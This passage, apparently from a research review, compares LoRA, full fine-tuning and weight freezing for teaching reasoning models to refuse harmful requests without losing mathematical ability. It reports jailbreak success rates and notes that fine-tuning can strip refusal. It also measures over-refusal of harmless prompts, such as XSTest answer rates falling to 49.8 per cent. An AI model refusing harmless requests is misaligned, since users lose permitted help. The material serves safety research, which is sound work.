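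With $C = 1$ and one spare direction, the bound is $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$ for a base task with an intrinsic dimension of 1.2, because the task's largest direction holds 83 per cent of the squared length of its weights. At an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the bound is 0.008. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used both intrinsic dimensions in simulations. They predict from their theory that LoRA works best when the new skill needs few directions and the old one is spread over many, which they believe is true of refusal and reasoning.

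A companion result shows that the loss on the refusal task after a rank-$r$ update is at least $C(1 - r/\text{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{ft}}))$. If refusal needed a change of intrinsic dimension 40, a rank-1 update would leave at least 97.5 per cent of the loss. In the experiments rank 1 was enough, so refusal probably did not need most of what full fine-tuning changed.

The theorem assumes that the two tasks' subspaces are orthogonal, so it cannot prove that refusal and reasoning have separate subspaces. If the two tasks used the same input directions but needed different outputs, learning one would overwrite the other at any rank.

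The theorem also assumes that training runs to convergence, which exaggerates the damage from full fine-tuning. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error on refusal by $1-2\eta s^2$ and the base-task weights by $1-2\eta\sigma^2$. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is a hundredth of $s^2$. By the time the refusal error has fallen to 1 per cent of its starting value, the base-task weights have shrunk by only 4.5 per cent, and the base-task loss is about 0.002 of $C$. Stopping there would avoid nearly all of the forgetting, even with every weight free to change. The large losses after five passes of DirectRefusal therefore need another explanation, such as over-refusal or real overlap between the tasks.

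### LoRA on chat models

In October 2025, Mou and colleagues used LoRA to train ordinary chat models on their safety data alone. The table compares the results with their full fine-tuning runs, which used either the same data alone or a mix of that data and general instructions. The jailbreak rows give the percentage of WildJailbreak prompts that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Model | Test | Before | Full, safety data | Full, mixed data | LoRA, safety data |
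|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreaks | 40.05 | 0.05 | 16.25 | 7.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 71.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreaks | 18.30 | 0.05 | 15.30 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Jailbreaks | 56.70 | 0.00 | 29.35 | 7.15 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.6 |

Qwen2.5-7B solved five fewer of the 500 mathematics problems after training with LoRA, compared with 54 fewer after full fine-tuning on the same data. Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell by only one point, whereas it had collapsed when refusals replaced the model's answers.

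LoRA made all three models safer than mixed-data training did, and two of them were also better at mathematics. This is good evidence that LoRA didn't preserve mathematics by teaching less refusal, even though it blocked fewer jailbreaks than full fine-tuning on safety data alone.

The damage did not build up over repeated training either. Mou and colleagues split the 15 kinds of jailbreak in their data into three groups and trained on one group after another. After three rounds of LoRA, Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score was 70.2, the same as after a single run on all the data, and Llama's was unchanged at 45.8.

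Xue and Mirzasoleiman, by contrast, found LoRA ineffective on a chat model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and attributed this to instruction following having a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning. Mou and colleagues' results show that LoRA does not fail on all chat models. Their models are about five times as large, and a larger model might spread the same skill over more directions. They also trained on varied jailbreaks and replies, while every DirectRefusal example uses the same six-word thought.

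The theorem does not straightforwardly explain the failure on the small model. Teaching refusal requires some change, so a rank-1 update to a single matrix has no spare rank and, by the theorem, should do no damage at any intrinsic dimension. But a real LoRA run updates dozens of matrices, and if refusal needs changes in only a few of them, the rest could count as spare. Training the chat and reasoning versions of one model on both groups' data, at two sizes, would show whether the failure depends on size, data or the skill being preserved.

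### Whether LoRA simply changes the model less

The distance the weights moved during training is a poor explanation for how much ability the models kept in Mou and colleagues' experiments. They measured this distance for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the Frobenius norm of each matrix's change. In most layers, LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, even though it trains far fewer parameters. Adding general instructions to full fine-tuning preserved more ability but also moved the weights much further. Smaller weight changes could still explain why LoRA preserved ability in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's runs, because their full fine-tuning used such a high learning rate.

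The effect of the weight changes on activations is more informative than their size. Mou and colleagues ran each model on harmless requests and on jailbreaks, and measured how far the last token's activation moved from the original model's. LoRA moved activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless requests and more on jailbreaks, so its weight changes, though larger, were better targeted.

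They attribute this to the orientation of the update. Singular value decomposition gives the input directions to which a matrix responds most strongly. For each weight matrix, they took the top eight such directions of the original weights and of the weight change, put them in the columns of $V_0$ and $V_\Delta$, and recorded the largest entry of

$$V_\Delta^{\top}V_0.$$

Each entry is the cosine between a direction from one set and a direction from the other. In the five matrices with the most overlap, the largest entry was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA builds a safety subspace nearly orthogonal to the one the model already uses.

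Random directions would give nearly the same figure as LoRA. A typical cosine between random vectors in 3,584 dimensions is about 0.017, but this measure takes the largest of 64 cosines in each of about 200 matrices, which for random vectors would be about 0.07. The LoRA update is about as orthogonal to the model's main directions as an arbitrary update would be, while full fine-tuning overlaps with them far more than chance would predict.

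LoRA's initialization may account for much of the near-orthogonality. In the usual implementation, $A$ begins as random numbers and $B$ as zeros. The input directions of the update come entirely from $A$, so if training changes $A$ only a little, those directions stay nearly random. Near-orthogonality would then be a property of LoRA, whatever skill is being trained.

A comparison with other skills suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Mou and colleagues trained LoRA updates for finance and for code on Llama-3.1-8B, using 4,000 examples each. Both overlapped more with the original weights than the safety update did, and both reduced the model's general performance more. Most studies of the safety tax lack this kind of control. However, the safety data may have been easier to learn, in which case $A$ would have changed less.

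The difference in overlap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was much smaller when Xue and Mirzasoleiman averaged over layers instead of picking the largest values. They tried to reduce the overlap further by penalising it during training, but this made little difference. They also removed the part of the finished update along the original weights' 64 main input and output directions. This lowered safety, so they scaled up the rest by as much as 25 per cent. The best of these models beat ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA, but coding results were mixed. If overlap with the main directions were the chief cause of lost reasoning, removing it should have helped more consistently.

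Those directions also relate to the model's abilities as a whole, including grammar and general knowledge. An update could avoid all of them and still disrupt a direction used only for mathematics.

### Freezing the weights that reasoning needs

LoRA limits how many directions refusal training can use, but it doesn't take into account where reasoning is stored. Chen, Li, He and Feng proposed an alternative, RPSA, in 2025. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes RPSA as identifying the parameters most important for reasoning and freezing them during safety training.

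It finds them with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For a weight $\theta_i$, the diagonal entry is

$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where the average runs over problems $x$ and solutions $y$. A weight has a large entry if small changes to it strongly affect how probable the model finds the solutions. Near a minimum of the reasoning loss, changing that weight alone by $\delta$ raises the loss by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}F_{ii}\delta^2$.

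Scoring weights one at a time can miss damage that many of them cause together. Suppose a hundred weights each have a diagonal entry of 0.01 and all push the model's output in the same direction, so the matrix entries for each pair of them are also 0.01. Increasing every weight by 1 raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 50$, but the diagonal entries alone give $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.5$. A method that froze only the weights with the largest diagonal entries might leave all hundred free. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), which studies how harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal, avoids this problem by looking for the combinations of weights to which safe behaviour is most sensitive. Its theory relates lost safety to how far training moves the weights along these combinations.

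Experiments that do the reverse, freezing the parts of a model that safety depends on while fine-tuning the rest, give some reason to doubt that confining refusal training to a few parameters would work. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) reviews several such attempts, including SPPFT, which freezes a group of middle layers. But an analysis of individual neurons found that freezing the safety-critical ones does not generally stop later fine-tuning from breaking the model's safety. Frozen weights can also stop working as intended when earlier layers change, because their inputs change.

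That failure may not carry over to RPSA. Fine-tuning a model to answer harmful requests trains directly against refusal, so it will remove refusal by changing other weights if that is possible. Refusal training doesn't train against mathematical ability in this way. If the loss of that ability is a side effect, freezing even some of the important weights could reduce it. The control would be to freeze the same number of randomly chosen weights.

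Reasoning mostly survived refusal training with a rank-1 LoRA update, even though such an update doesn't protect any particular weights. This makes it less likely that developers need to locate reasoning in a model to preserve it.

### Hard requests and harmless ones

A small update might teach a model to recognise only blatantly harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks because, they said, defending against them usually takes more than fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues did test jailbreaks from outside their training data, and the attacks' low success rates are good evidence that LoRA can teach refusal that generalises.

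It generalised better when the training data was more varied. When Qwen2.5-7B had seen only the first group of jailbreak types, 32.55 per cent of WildJailbreak prompts still succeeded. The figure fell to 21.70 per cent after the second group and 14.55 per cent after the third. Full fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation gave 33.45, 22.90 and 21.35 per cent on the same schedule, so the high success rate after the first group was not specific to LoRA.

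LoRA can also fail to teach refusal. With direct preference optimisation, it lowered the jailbreak success rate of Qwen2.5-7B only from 40.05 to 29.40 per cent, while full fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 15.95 per cent. The LoRA model's MATH-500 score rose slightly, from 71.2 to 71.6, but a model that learns little refusal is unlikely to lose much reasoning ability anyway.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports a more extreme case, in which a rank-16 update trained on the original DirectRefusal examples left s1.1-7B's safety score unchanged at 38.3 per cent. The same set-up reached 98.7 per cent when the examples were in the model's own words. The failed run used a lower learning rate than Xue and Mirzasoleiman's and a multiplier of 1 instead of 16, which may be why data that worked for them had so little effect. Five of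 the run's eight benchmark scores are also identical to the untrained model's, so either the update did almost nothing or some of the figures are copying errors.

The larger gap in the evidence is over-refusal, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not measure. A rank-1 update affects any prompt whose representation has a component along $\mathbf{a}$. If that direction partly encodes alarming words, a harmless question about killing a computer process could trigger a refusal. Nothing in the training data would correct this, because it contained only harmful requests.

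After LoRA training, Mou and colleagues' models answered ordinary requests about as well as before, but full fine-tuning on safety data alone often made the models refuse such requests. On MT-Bench, which rates open-ended answers out of ten, Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.65 before training, 7.64 after LoRA and 6.64 after full fine-tuning on safety data alone. Mistral-7B fell from 6.55 to 6.20 with LoRA and to 3.08 with full fine-tuning. But MT-Bench contains few harmless questions that sound dangerous, the kind models most often refuse by mistake.

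The training data seem to matter a great deal for whether a model still answers harmless prompts. After full fine-tuning on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples, s1.1-7B answered only 49.8 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, down from 100 per cent. After training on R1-ACT, which includes harmless requests, it answered 81.2 per cent. After training on just ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful, it answered 43.8 per cent.

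LoRA need not cause over-refusal if the training target is selective. Li and colleagues trained reasoning models to imitate the activations of safer, pruned versions of themselves, applying LoRA updates to only a few layers. This made four models safer without reducing their reasoning performance. According to the summary of Wang's (2025) talk, *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, the models rarely refused harmless prompts.
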